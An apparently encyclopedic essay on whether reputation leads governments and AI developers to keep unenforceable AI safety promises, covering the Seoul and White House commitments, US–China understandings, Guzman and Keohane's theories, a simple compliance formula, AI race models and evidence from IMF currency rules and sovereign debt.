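# Reputation for Compliance in AI Agreements

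## What is a reputation for compliance, and which AI promises could it cover?

A reputation for compliance is how likely others think a government or company is to keep its promises, based on its past conduct. Scholars of international law and politics use the idea to explain why states honour agreements that nobody can enforce. If a state breaks its word, others may trust it less and offer it fewer or worse deals. The same reasoning applies to companies, which depend on customers, investors, staff and regulators.

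Since 2023, governments and AI developers have made many promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers have promised to test models before release and to publish their safety rules. Governments have promised, among other things, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Few of these promises carry a penalty for breaking them. If keeping one becomes inconvenient, reputation is one of the few things besides conviction that could still lead a government or developer to keep it.

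### The parts of the idea

A reputation for compliance has five parts: a promisor, a promise, a record of conduct that others can observe, an audience, and something the audience can give or withhold. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments, show how the parts fit together. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made them public on 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul. The full text names sixteen organisations, including Amazon, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and is available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

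Each of the sixteen companies is a separate promisor, and each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. The record is easy to check because a framework either appears by the date or does not. The audience includes the company's home government, which can tighten or relax regulation, and business customers, who can buy elsewhere. The company's reputational stake is the future benefits it would lose if this audience concluded that it had broken its word.

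Other promises in the same text leave less evidence of whether companies kept them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. An outsider can judge whether a company kept that promise only with some knowledge of the company's own risk assessments. The companies also promised to be public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. A government may therefore see more of a company's record than a newspaper does, and the two may reach different conclusions about the company.

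A report also needs readers if it is to change what anyone believes about the company that wrote it. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the reports that 24 organisations had filed under a voluntary G7 scheme by late November 2025. They also surveyed the wider AI community, receiving 110 responses, and interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme. They found uncertainty about what the reports were for and who was meant to use them.

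A party breaches a promise when it acts against the promise while it is still in force. It rewrites a promise when it changes the text of its own promise, before or after the terms begin to bind. The Seoul commitments leave room for rewriting because they let companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons. An audience might still think less of a company that rewrites often, but that would be an inference about the company's reliability, not a record of a broken promise.

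### Resolve and popularity

Writers on war and deterrence more often discuss a reputation for resolve, the belief that a government will carry out its threats. In 2025, China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). This gave other governments some evidence that Beijing was ready to retaliate, but little about whether it would report an AI incident after promising to do so. A government can even strengthen its reputation for resolve while damaging its reputation for compliance, as when it breaks an agreement to prove that it meant a threat.

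A reputation for compliance is also different from general popularity. A company can sell well-liked products and have a poor record of keeping its promises, and an unpopular government can follow its treaties scrupulously. Surveys of how much people like a company or country are therefore weak evidence about its reputation for compliance.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives three reasons why a self-interested state might comply with international law: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Under reciprocity, the injured party responds to a breach by no longer performing its own side of the bargain. Under retaliation, it acts to hurt the offender, usually harming itself to some degree too. Reputation matters because people who learn of the breach, including many whom it never harmed, consider the offender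 less reliable. They then refuse its next proposal, or ask for more safeguards and better terms. They need not want to punish the offender to respond this way, because a promise from an unreliable partner is worth less to them.

Which of the three can apply depends on who made the promise to whom. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a communication channel for AI incidents. With two parties, reciprocity is at least possible, because if one government stopped sharing information, the other could stop too, and both would lose.

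For a declaration by nearly thirty states, however, reciprocity and retaliation work poorly, which leaves reputation. A government that reciprocated by dropping its own safety testing because one other signatory had done so would endanger its own population and that of every signatory that had complied. Retaliation burdens the state that imposes it while all the others share the benefit, so each would rather wait for someone else to act. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a commentary on Guzman's book, notes that Guzman also considers reciprocity and retaliation ineffective in multilateral settings.

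Much the same is true of a company's promises to the public, because customers have made no matching promise that they could withdraw. Reciprocity does operate between rival developers, but it discourages compliance, since a company that skips a safety test gives its competitors a reason to skip theirs.

### Promises without a court

A judge can order payment under an ordinary commercial contract, but most AI promises have no such enforcement. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed an agreement on safety controls at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. Trump called the agreement "morally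 binding". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), he also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and of a person to oversee it. Such a committee could observe and publicise the companies' conduct, but it could not fine anyone without a statute.

The enforcement gap is wider between governments. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and courts cannot enforce soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding. If a government breaks such a commitment, the other party's leverage is mostly in how it responds the next time that government wants something. Some observers consider this far too little for AI. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society,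 argued in response to the White House agreement that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The idea belongs to the institutionalist school of international relations, whose best-known text is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Institutionalists agree with realists that states pursue their own interests with no authority above them, but argue that cooperation can still last because rules, meetings and reports make conduct visible, and governments that expect to keep dealing with one another have something to lose by cheating. Realists reply that states mostly promise what they already meant to do, and break those promises when their interests change. A third school, constructivism, puts more weight on what governments come to regard as proper behaviour, which could sustain a promise even where nobody was watching.

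AI diplomacy does involve the kind of repeated dealings institutionalists have in mind. Wu reports that at their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese leaders scheduled an AI dialogue for November and planned to meet again in Shenzhen and then in Florida. They also extended a trade truce by two months and continued talks on rare earths, so each government would soon want something from the other again. The companies at the White House also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

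### Signing and complying

It is disputed whether a signature alone can improve a reputation for compliance. Guzman gives the example of Bolivia, which has no coast. Bolivia cannot sensibly earn a better reputation by promising to keep its seaports open, because it gives up nothing by making the promise and could hardly break it.

The Opinio Juris commentator thinks this is how most members of the International Criminal Court gain credit. Few of them send forces abroad, so they have to do little to follow the court's rules, yet they look better for having joined than the United States, which does send forces abroad and looks worse for having stayed out. Benjamin Davis, a reader commenting on the post, adds that even a treaty that places no burden on a state may be worth signing for reputation, because its text can state an obligation more clearly than existing practice does.

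Both positions apply to AI. Many governments that signed summit declarations have no frontier developer on their territory. The Associated Press observes that some steps in the White House agreement of September 2026 are ones the companies already take in some form or had promised before. Guzman's usage is more exact. A belief about whether someone keeps promises should shift most when keeping one was inconvenient, and a record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence about harder ones. The commentator also describes something real, a reputation for being willing to join, and a government or company may sign mainly to acquire it. It is better to keep the two reputations separate, because people who have seen only a signature have not yet seen any compliance.

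### The main AI promises

The table below lists the main promises, first by companies and then by governments. Few of the texts name an audience, so the audience column lists those who have something the promisor wants. Duball calls the White House agreement of September 2026 the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

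| Promise | Date | Promisor | Audience | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023, with more companies in September 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; then eight others | US government, customers, the public | None | Test models internally and with outside experts before release |
| Companies' own frontier safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Individual developers, beginning with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Customers, staff, investors, regulators | Voluntary at first; California now requires large developers to publish and follow one | Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
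| Seoul commitments | May 2024, with more companies by February 2025 | Nine US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and seven organisations from elsewhere (Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) | Home governments, the British and South Korean hosts, customers | None | Publish a safety framework before the summit in France |
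| White House Joint Commitment | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | US government, investors, the public | None | Have an independent outside auditor assess internal controls |
| Summit declarations | Bletchley, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | Varies; at Bletchley 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Other signatories, AI companies, voters | Soft law | Bletchley: build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks |
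| G7 Hiroshima process | Policy framework, December 2023; Trento Declaration, March 2024 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Partner governments, AI developers | Soft law | Develop ways to monitor how companies apply the code of conduct |
| Military AI declarations | US-led Political Declaration, February 2023; Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 50 states for each | Allies, rivals, voters | Soft law | Political Declaration: give military AI explicit, well-defined uses |
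| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Each other, allies | Political understanding | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China understanding on AI incidents | September 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Each other, allies | Political understanding | Set up a communication channel for AI incidents |
| US–China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Each other, allies | Political understanding | Involve humans in military decisions that use AI |

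In a few of these cases it is not obvious who promised what. The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct that encourages developers to take eleven actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. The governments themselves made a narrower promise at Trento, to develop monitoring of the code with the help of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose reporting scheme opened in February 2025. A company that has never endorsed the code has promised nothing under it, but if a company files a report, it has publicly described its own practices and its audience can hold it to that description.

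Trump signed the Joint Commitment alongside the executives, so the US president is both a party to the agreement and part of its audience. Accounts differ on how firmly the companies bound themselves. Mascellino writes that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they later become law. A Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, presents the same four layers of controls as things companies are urged or asked to do. An audience that accepts the Reuters account would have less reason to call a missing audit a breach.

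The terms of the November 2026 understanding are the hardest to establish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in a television interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) gives a narrower version, about major military decisions, and adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

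## How would reputation make a government or company keep its word?

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane tries to show that even governments that care only about their own interests would keep some promises they would rather break. He begins with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two suspects in separate rooms must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

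Two AI developers that have promised to test their models thoroughly can be in a similar position. Both would be safer if both kept their promise, but each gains time on its rival by cutting its tests short.

### Why repeated dealings change the answer

The suspects confess because they play only once. If they faced the same choice repeatedly, betrayal would bring retaliation in later rounds, and silence could become the better policy for both. Keohane cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that a simple strategy called tit for tat does well in repeated games of this kind. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Repetition encourages cooperation only if the players care enough about later rounds and are willing to retaliate, since others can exploit a player who never does.

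Governments deal with one another repeatedly and on many subjects. Keohane therefore distinguishes a government's wider interest from its "myopic self-interest", meaning the best choice on one issue alone. He imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas that would violate international trade rules. Quotas may be attractive on that issue alone, but the government also wants to sell semiconductors abroad, and its trading partners may be less willing to open their markets after it breaks the rules.

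Keohane doubts that fear of retaliation is enough to stop the government from breaking the rule. Members of the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without success. He also doubts that concern about precedent is enough. One violation can encourage others, but the damage spreads over everyone, and a self-interested government counts only its own small share. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms the government that broke the rule.

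That cost arises in three steps: other governments see the breach, trust the offender less, and then offer it fewer or worse deals.

Keohane explains the last step with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they offer less for every car, and some owners of sound cars decide not to sell. A dealer with a good reputation can charge more. Promises between governments have the same problem, and Keohane concludes that secrecy can be a handicap, though many officials would dispute this. If a government makes its decisions in secret, its partners cannot judge how firmly its officials support a deal, so they trust its promises less even when it is sincere. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets outsiders watch how it makes safety decisions should get more credit for its promises than a secretive rival with equally good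 intentions.

The argument holds only if the parties expect to deal with each other again, monitor each other's conduct, and actually offer less in return for promises from those who broke earlier ones. Keohane also cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann's point that concern for reputation gives nobody a reason to obey a rule when others can't see whether they obey it.

### When keeping a promise pays

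Keohane makes the argument in words. A short formula, of a kind common in the study of repeated games, shows how its parts combine. A promisor complies when

g ≤ p × δL / (1 − δ)

Here g is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, and L is what the promisor loses in each later period because its audience trusts it less. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the promisor cares about the next period compared with the present one, and p is the chance that others see the breach and believe it happened. A loss of L counts as δL today if it comes in the next period, δ²L if it comes one period later, and so on. These add up to δL/(1 − δ), which is the promisor's reputational stake at today's value. The promisor multiplies this stake by p because it may get away with the breach.

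Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion of business in every later year if its customers stopped trusting it (L = 2), the customers have an even chance of discovering a broken promise (p = 0.5), and the developer is patient (δ = 0.9). The right-hand side is then 9, so the developer keeps its promise unless breaking it would bring in more than $9 billion. If δ is only 0.5, perhaps because the developer is short of cash and may not survive long, the threshold drops to $1 billion. Secrecy lowers the threshold nearly as much. If δ is 0.9 but the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the threshold is $1.8 billion.

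The formula treats the loss as permanent, which may overstate how strongly reputation deters a developer from breaking its word. If customers forgave the patient developer after five years, its threshold would fall from $9 billion to about $3.7 billion.

The values that matter are the promisor's own estimates when it decides. *What Should We Ask Reputation to Do?* (Stephan, 2019) defines the reputational consequences of an act as the effect the actor expects news of it to have on people it will deal with later. That news usually arrives through intermediaries such as journalists, campaign groups and courts, whose own reputations affect whether anyone believes them. Stephan takes an example from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. After The Guardian published a story about misconduct by French troops, President François Hollande declared that France would not tolerate it. The investigation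 that followed was slow and led to no prosecutions. Many people knew about the breach, but a statement was enough to satisfy most of them. A promisor that expects a statement to be enough will put a low value on L even when p is high.

### How an audience changes its mind

L depends on how much a breach changes what the audience believes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate that change.

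Suppose an audience thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is reliable and a 40% chance that it is an opportunist, which keeps its promises only when convenient. Reliable developers keep 95% of their promises and opportunists keep 50%. Among 100 such developers, 60 are reliable, and 57 of those keep a given promise. The other 40 are opportunists, and 20 of those keep it. Of the 77 that keep the promise, 57 are reliable, so seeing a developer keep it raises the audience's estimate that the developer is reliable from 60% to 74%. Only 3 reliable developers break the promise, compared with 20 opportunists, so one clear breach lowers the estimate from 60% to 3 in 23, or 13%.

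In the table, a partner considering another deal gains 1 if the developer keeps its next promise and loses 2 if the developer breaks it.

| What the audience has seen | Belief that the developer is reliable | Chance it keeps its next promise | Average value of a deal to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 77% | +0.31 |
| One kept promise | 74% | 83% | +0.50 |
| One clear breach | 13% | 56% | −0.32 |

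After the breach, the partner would reject the deal unless the developer paid at least 0.32 to make up for the risk or accepted safeguards that reduced the partner's possible loss. Trust also takes longer to rebuild than to lose, since the developer would have to keep four promises in a row before the partner again put the chance of it keeping the next one above 60%. However, a developer with a bad reputation has less reason to keep its word, because a second breach would lower the partner's estimate only from 56% to 51%.

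These results assume that reliable developers rarely break promises. If they broke 30% of them, perhaps because technical change kept making old promises impractical, one breach would lower the audience's belief only from 60% to 47%. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, similarly suggests that changed circumstances have made some of NATO members' Cold War commitments partly outdated and less binding, and that breaking such a commitment does less harm to a state's reputation. AI promises can become outdated much faster. A promise to run a particular test becomes much less useful once every new model passes the test easily, and an audience may reasonably forgive a developer for dropping it.

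Guzman wrote the essay as a reply to the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who doubt that international law can solve problems involving many states. In his version of the theory, observers know roughly what a state stands to gain by complying or defecting, and they revise their opinion of it only if it does something they did not expect. This is why landlocked Bolivia earns no credit for keeping a promise to leave its seaports open. Similarly, a state in a civil war loses little reputation by neglecting an environmental treaty, because nobody expects it to send inspectors through the fighting.

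In Guzman's model, a state has a good reputation if observers expect it to comply as long as the burden of complying is no greater than some level X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. Both kinds of state comply when the burden is below Y, and neither does when it is above X. Observers therefore learn most from moderately burdensome promises, between Y and X, because only the first kind of state keeps them.

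### Leaders leave and states remain

A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide whether it keeps its word usually hold office for a few years. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster 2009), a response to Guzman's later book, argues that Guzman treats the state as one long-lived person and so exaggerates the weight of reputation in its decisions. A government with two years left in office has reason to count only the losses from those two years and ignore those that fall on its successors. In the numerical example above, counting only two later periods would cut the patient promisor's threshold from 9 to about 1.7.

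The effect of reputation varies over time and between governments. Brewster suggests that an American president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than when seeking re-election. Political parties outlive their leaders, but they too must win the next election. A secure dictator may plan decades ahead, while one facing a revolt may think only about next month. Historians also cannot judge how patient a leader was from how long the leader ended up serving. Gerhard Schröder was German chancellor from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002, and he may have expected to lose too.

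Executives may also leave before a breach hurts their company, but owning shares partly solves this problem, and governments have no equivalent. If investors expect a breach to lose the company business for years, its share price should fall at once, and executives who own shares lose money while they are still in charge. This works only if investors notice the breach and expect customers or regulators to care about it.

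When a government changes, the audience also has to decide whose conduct it has been watching. Brewster's example is the American treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had damaged the country's reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. If foreign governments blamed the policies of George W. Bush's administration, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take several elections in which voters chose more moderate leaders. If they blamed a constitution that gives any president great freedom in wartime, only constitutional reform or a long record of restraint would help.

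If a reputation belongs to the state rather than to its current leaders, no leader can do much to change it. Such a reputation may help others predict what the state will do, but it gives the leader little reason to comply, which is awkward for the theory that reputation makes states keep their word. Reputation has the most influence on leaders who expect to stay in office and whose audience judges them on their own conduct.

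The American understanding with China on nuclear weapons shows how hard it can be to tell whether conduct reflects on a country or on its leader. Joe Biden reached it with Xi Jinping in November 2024, two months before leaving office. If Beijing considered it a statement of Biden's own policy, later American conduct would reveal something about Donald Trump but little about whether the United States keeps its word. China's record is easier to attribute because Xi was still in office two years later.

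### When exclusion defeats the purpose

Guzman is most hopeful about reputation in agreements among many states, where reciprocity and retaliation work badly. Every member can lower its opinion of an offender without losing anything, and the others may then shut the offender out of many kinds of cooperation. Brewster answers that exclusion makes no sense when an agreement needs every state to take part. Members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions, would not have helped the climate by keeping a state that missed its target out of the next agreement. They might have done better to offer it money or an easier target.

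AI safety agreements are open to the same objection. If governments expelled a country for hiding a dangerous incident, they would lose the information it still provided, and its developers would carry on under fewer rules. To be deterred, a country must expect to lose something outside the agreement, such as trade or security cooperation, but its reputation in those fields may be separate from its reputation on AI. Companies are more exposed, because a bank can stop buying from an unreliable developer without weakening anybody's safety rules.

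Brewster's remaining objection is that the theory can explain any outcome. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002, in violation of world trade rules, supporters of Guzman's account could have predicted either lasting damage to America's standing in every kind of negotiation or slight damage confined to trade in politically sensitive goods such as steel and textiles. In a longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Brewster compares reputation in such accounts to an error term, the part of a statistical model that covers whatever the other parts don't explain.

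The compliance formula does not solve this problem, because anyone can choose a value of L afterwards that fits what happened. It does predict that, other things being equal, promisors will break their word more often when they can hide it, when they expect to leave office soon and when they have little future business with the people they made the promise to. To test more exact predictions, a researcher would have to measure L independently, from what partners offered the promisor before and after a breach.

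### High stakes and the end of the game

Guzman concedes that reputation can tip a close decision, but that a large enough gain from breaking a promise will outweigh it. He expects this to happen more often in national security than in trade. Many of the most important AI promises concern national security or could come to concern it.

His own account of surprise makes the concession more serious than it seems. If the temptation to break a promise is overwhelming, observers expect the breach and learn little from it. Suppose that under such pressure 90% of reliable promisors would break their word, along with 95% of opportunists. If observers had thought a promisor 60% likely to be reliable, one breach would lower that estimate to 59%, so the promisor would make a very large gain and keep nearly all of its reputation.

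*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that scholars have defined reputational costs too narrowly, as exclusion from future treaties, and that breaking international law on security can also make a state look like a threat. Other states might then arm or form alliances against it, which could harm it far more than losing a treaty. This gives states a real reason to comply, but the reason is fear of looking dangerous rather than fear of being known for breaking promises. A state with that fear may behave well without caring whether anyone believes its promises. In a tense rivalry, its opponents may also consider it a threat whatever it does.

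An AI race might also end the repeated dealings on which the argument depends. If one developer or country gained a decisive lead, an advantage so large that nobody could catch up or resist, it might no longer need the trust of those it had deceived. Suppose a patient developer, with δ at 0.9, believes that each year there is a one-in-three chance that somebody will win the race outright. The next year then matters only if the race is still on, so its effective weight falls to 0.6. With p at 0.5 and L at 2, the threshold drops from 9 to 1.5. The race also raises g, because breaking the promise may improve the developer's own chance of winning.

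### What recent models of AI races find

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the pessimistic view. It models the race to artificial general intelligence as one in which the winner takes almost the whole prize and a catastrophe would harm everyone. Under those assumptions, it finds that racing for a decisive advantage is the only rational strategy, even when the catastrophe could threaten human existence. A player that fully counts its own losses from a catastrophe still deploys too early for society, because it ignores its rival's equal losses. A promise to slow down would have little force in such a race, because the player keeping it would give up nearly everything for a good reputation with people it might never need again.

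Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow AI capabilities progress so that safety work could catch up. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may rise but never falls as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

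The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for AI development to outpace safety work. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, since each is a sensible response to a rival doing the same. Faster safety progress and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain.

Firms in the model make no promises, but its results suggest where promises could matter. At low risk, a pledge to slow down would probably fail because each firm would gain by breaking it. At high risk, the firms would slow down without a pledge. A credible pledge could make the most difference at intermediate risk, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to. The pledge would work mainly by changing what the rival expects, and a record of kept promises would make it more believable.

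The two models differ most in what they assume about second place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that little is left for anyone but the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm still earns profits and can catch up, so the game goes on and the leader has ongoing profits to protect. Nobody yet knows which assumption fits advanced AI better. Anyone who expects the first has little reason to trust reputation near the end of the race, even if it has worked well until then.

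*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three pressures that keep developers racing: they discount the future, they compete for the prize, and part of the danger each one creates falls on others. In the compliance formula, discounting lowers δ and the contest raises g. The danger to others does not appear, because a self-interested promisor ignores it unless somebody penalizes it for creating that danger. Even a developer with a perfect record of keeping its promises might therefore promise too little.

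There is also some evidence from people playing simplified races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, which its researchers also had frontier language models play. In each round, two companies choose between a safe move that advances them by 1 and an unsafe move that advances them by 1.5. Unsafe moves always earn more in the current round, but they can later make a company lose everything it has earned. After the fifth round, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so players never know when their dealings will end.

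*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players responded to what their opponent had done before. This fits the theory's assumption that past conduct affects later dealings, although here a player with an unsafe record could face unsafe choices in return rather than lose a deal. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which suggests that a promise a developer makes while ahead may be a poor guide to what it will do after a rival overtakes it. Volunteers in a short game have much less to lose than a real company, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

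### Why developers may still need to be trusted

Treating AI development as a race with a single finish leaves out most of what developers do. They release new models several times a year, and customers decide each time whether to believe them. Their suppliers of chips and computing power could serve a rival first, and their researchers could leave for one. Customers, suppliers and researchers can all respond to a breach long before anyone wins the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't depend on these groups, because development has no direct cost and profits depend only on the two firms' capabilities. Reputation could matter more in a model that included them.

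Frequent releases probably help mainly by reducing g, the gain from breaking a promise. When rivals release new models every few months, the lead a developer gains by skipping one round of tests may last only until the next release. Frequent releases also let customers punish a developer sooner, but this effect is probably smaller. For the impatient developer from earlier, with an annual δ of 0.5 and a threshold of $1 billion, quarterly punishments of $0.5 billion each would raise the threshold only to about $1.3 billion.

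This reply is persuasive for ordinary commercial competition but weaker for the situation that worries the pessimists. A developer depends on its customers only while it needs their money, and customers mostly judge it by the models it has released. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, so the firm gains more by abandoning restraint. Inspection inside the laboratories would raise p, but it might not be enough at the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability in the final stage, when one side could break out.

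## Do states that break agreements pay for it?

If reputation makes governments keep their promises, a government that breaks one should get fewer or worse deals afterwards. To test this, researchers need records of what each government promised, whether it kept its promises, and what deals others offered it later. Few international promises leave such records. Currency rules, government debt, military alliances and investment treaties come closest.

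### Currency rules and the selection problem

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. One promise in its founding treaty is unusually easy to study. Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members can delay acceptance indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw it later. The IMF rarely punishes violators, but it publishes data on each member's policies, so outsiders can tell who is complying.

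Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. After allowing for economic conditions and past policy, she estimated that a government had an 87% chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69% chance if it had. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a government had last used restrictions, and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons argues that traders and investors doubt a government that has only just lifted its restrictions, and that accepting Article VIII gives the government more to lose if it brings them back.

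Her results for the governments that had accepted the rule fit this explanation. These governments broke it more often when their neighbours did, perhaps because investors learn little about one government from a breach when the whole region is doing the same. Governments that investors rated highly for the rule of law, and so had more reputation to lose, broke it less often. Pressure from the IMF explains the pattern poorly, since governments borrowing from it restricted payments more, not less. However, Simmons inferred the reputational penalty from what governments did and did not measure it directly. The Dominican Republic was bound by Article VIII and restricted payments in all 31 years of the data, and her analysis does not show what consequences this had for the country.

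Governments also choose whether to sign, so those that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway. This selection problem is the main point of von Stein's (2005) reply, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* She compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, comparing their health with everyone else's reveals little about whether the drug works.

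In the same data, governments bound by Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for other governments. Much of that difference existed before governments signed. Among those that eventually accepted the rule, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in the years before they accepted it. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions before signing.

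Some motives for signing, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, don't appear in economic statistics. Von Stein therefore built a model that jointly estimates which governments sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. If governments that are more likely to sign than the measured factors predict are also less likely to restrict payments than those factors predict, the model treats both as effects of a shared, unmeasured cause. On this estimate, Article VIII lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government lifted them and by almost nothing after that.

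Von Stein concludes that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that don't mean to comply, because qualifying for it takes enough effort to deter them. Investors can therefore learn something useful from a signature, even if a government faces little penalty for breaking the promise later.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that signs probably intends to comply, but something unforeseen may later tempt it to break the treaty, and its signature then gives it a reason to keep complying. They also argued that a government may lift its restrictions early because it is about to sign and fears looking inconsistent. If so, the treaty causes some of the improvement that comes before signature.

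Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's correction for selection explained little of why her estimate was lower. Without that correction, the peak effect in her model rose only from 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from a technical choice about how to account for the time since a government last used restrictions. They then paired governments that signed with similar ones that did not, matching them on past restrictions, income, trade and signs that they wanted to open the economy.

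| Analysis | Who is compared | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | All signatories and all non-signatories | 50 points |
| Simmons | Countries with similar economic conditions and past policy | 18 points; 27 at the peak |
| von Stein | As above, with a correction for unmeasured reasons to sign | 13 points in the first year after restrictions end; almost none later |
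| Simmons and Hopkins | Signatories paired with similar non-signatories | 18 points in the year of signing; 24 in the next year |

The paired comparison could use only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, its margin of error for the year after signing runs from 4 to 43 points, and it cannot correct for motives that don't show up in the data. But even von Stein's estimate shows the treaty having some effect just after a government has lifted its restrictions, when reimposing them is easiest. Article VIII therefore probably constrains governments for a short time, although nobody has established by how much.

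A selection problem affects most evidence on compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The same doubt applies when companies promise AI measures they were already taking.

### What lenders charge after a default

Government debt allows a more direct test, because each time a government borrows, the interest rate partly reflects how much lenders trust it to repay. Lenders have few ways to force a foreign government to repay, so they have good reason to care about its record.

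In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Tomz studied lending to governments over three centuries. In his theory, investors are wary of first-time borrowers and offer better terms as a government builds up a record of payment. As in Guzman's theory, unexpected behavior affects reputation most. Investors think better of a government that keeps paying through a depression in which others default, and worse of one that defaults in good times. Tomz found that new borrowers did pay higher interest than established ones, and that their rates fell as they kept paying.

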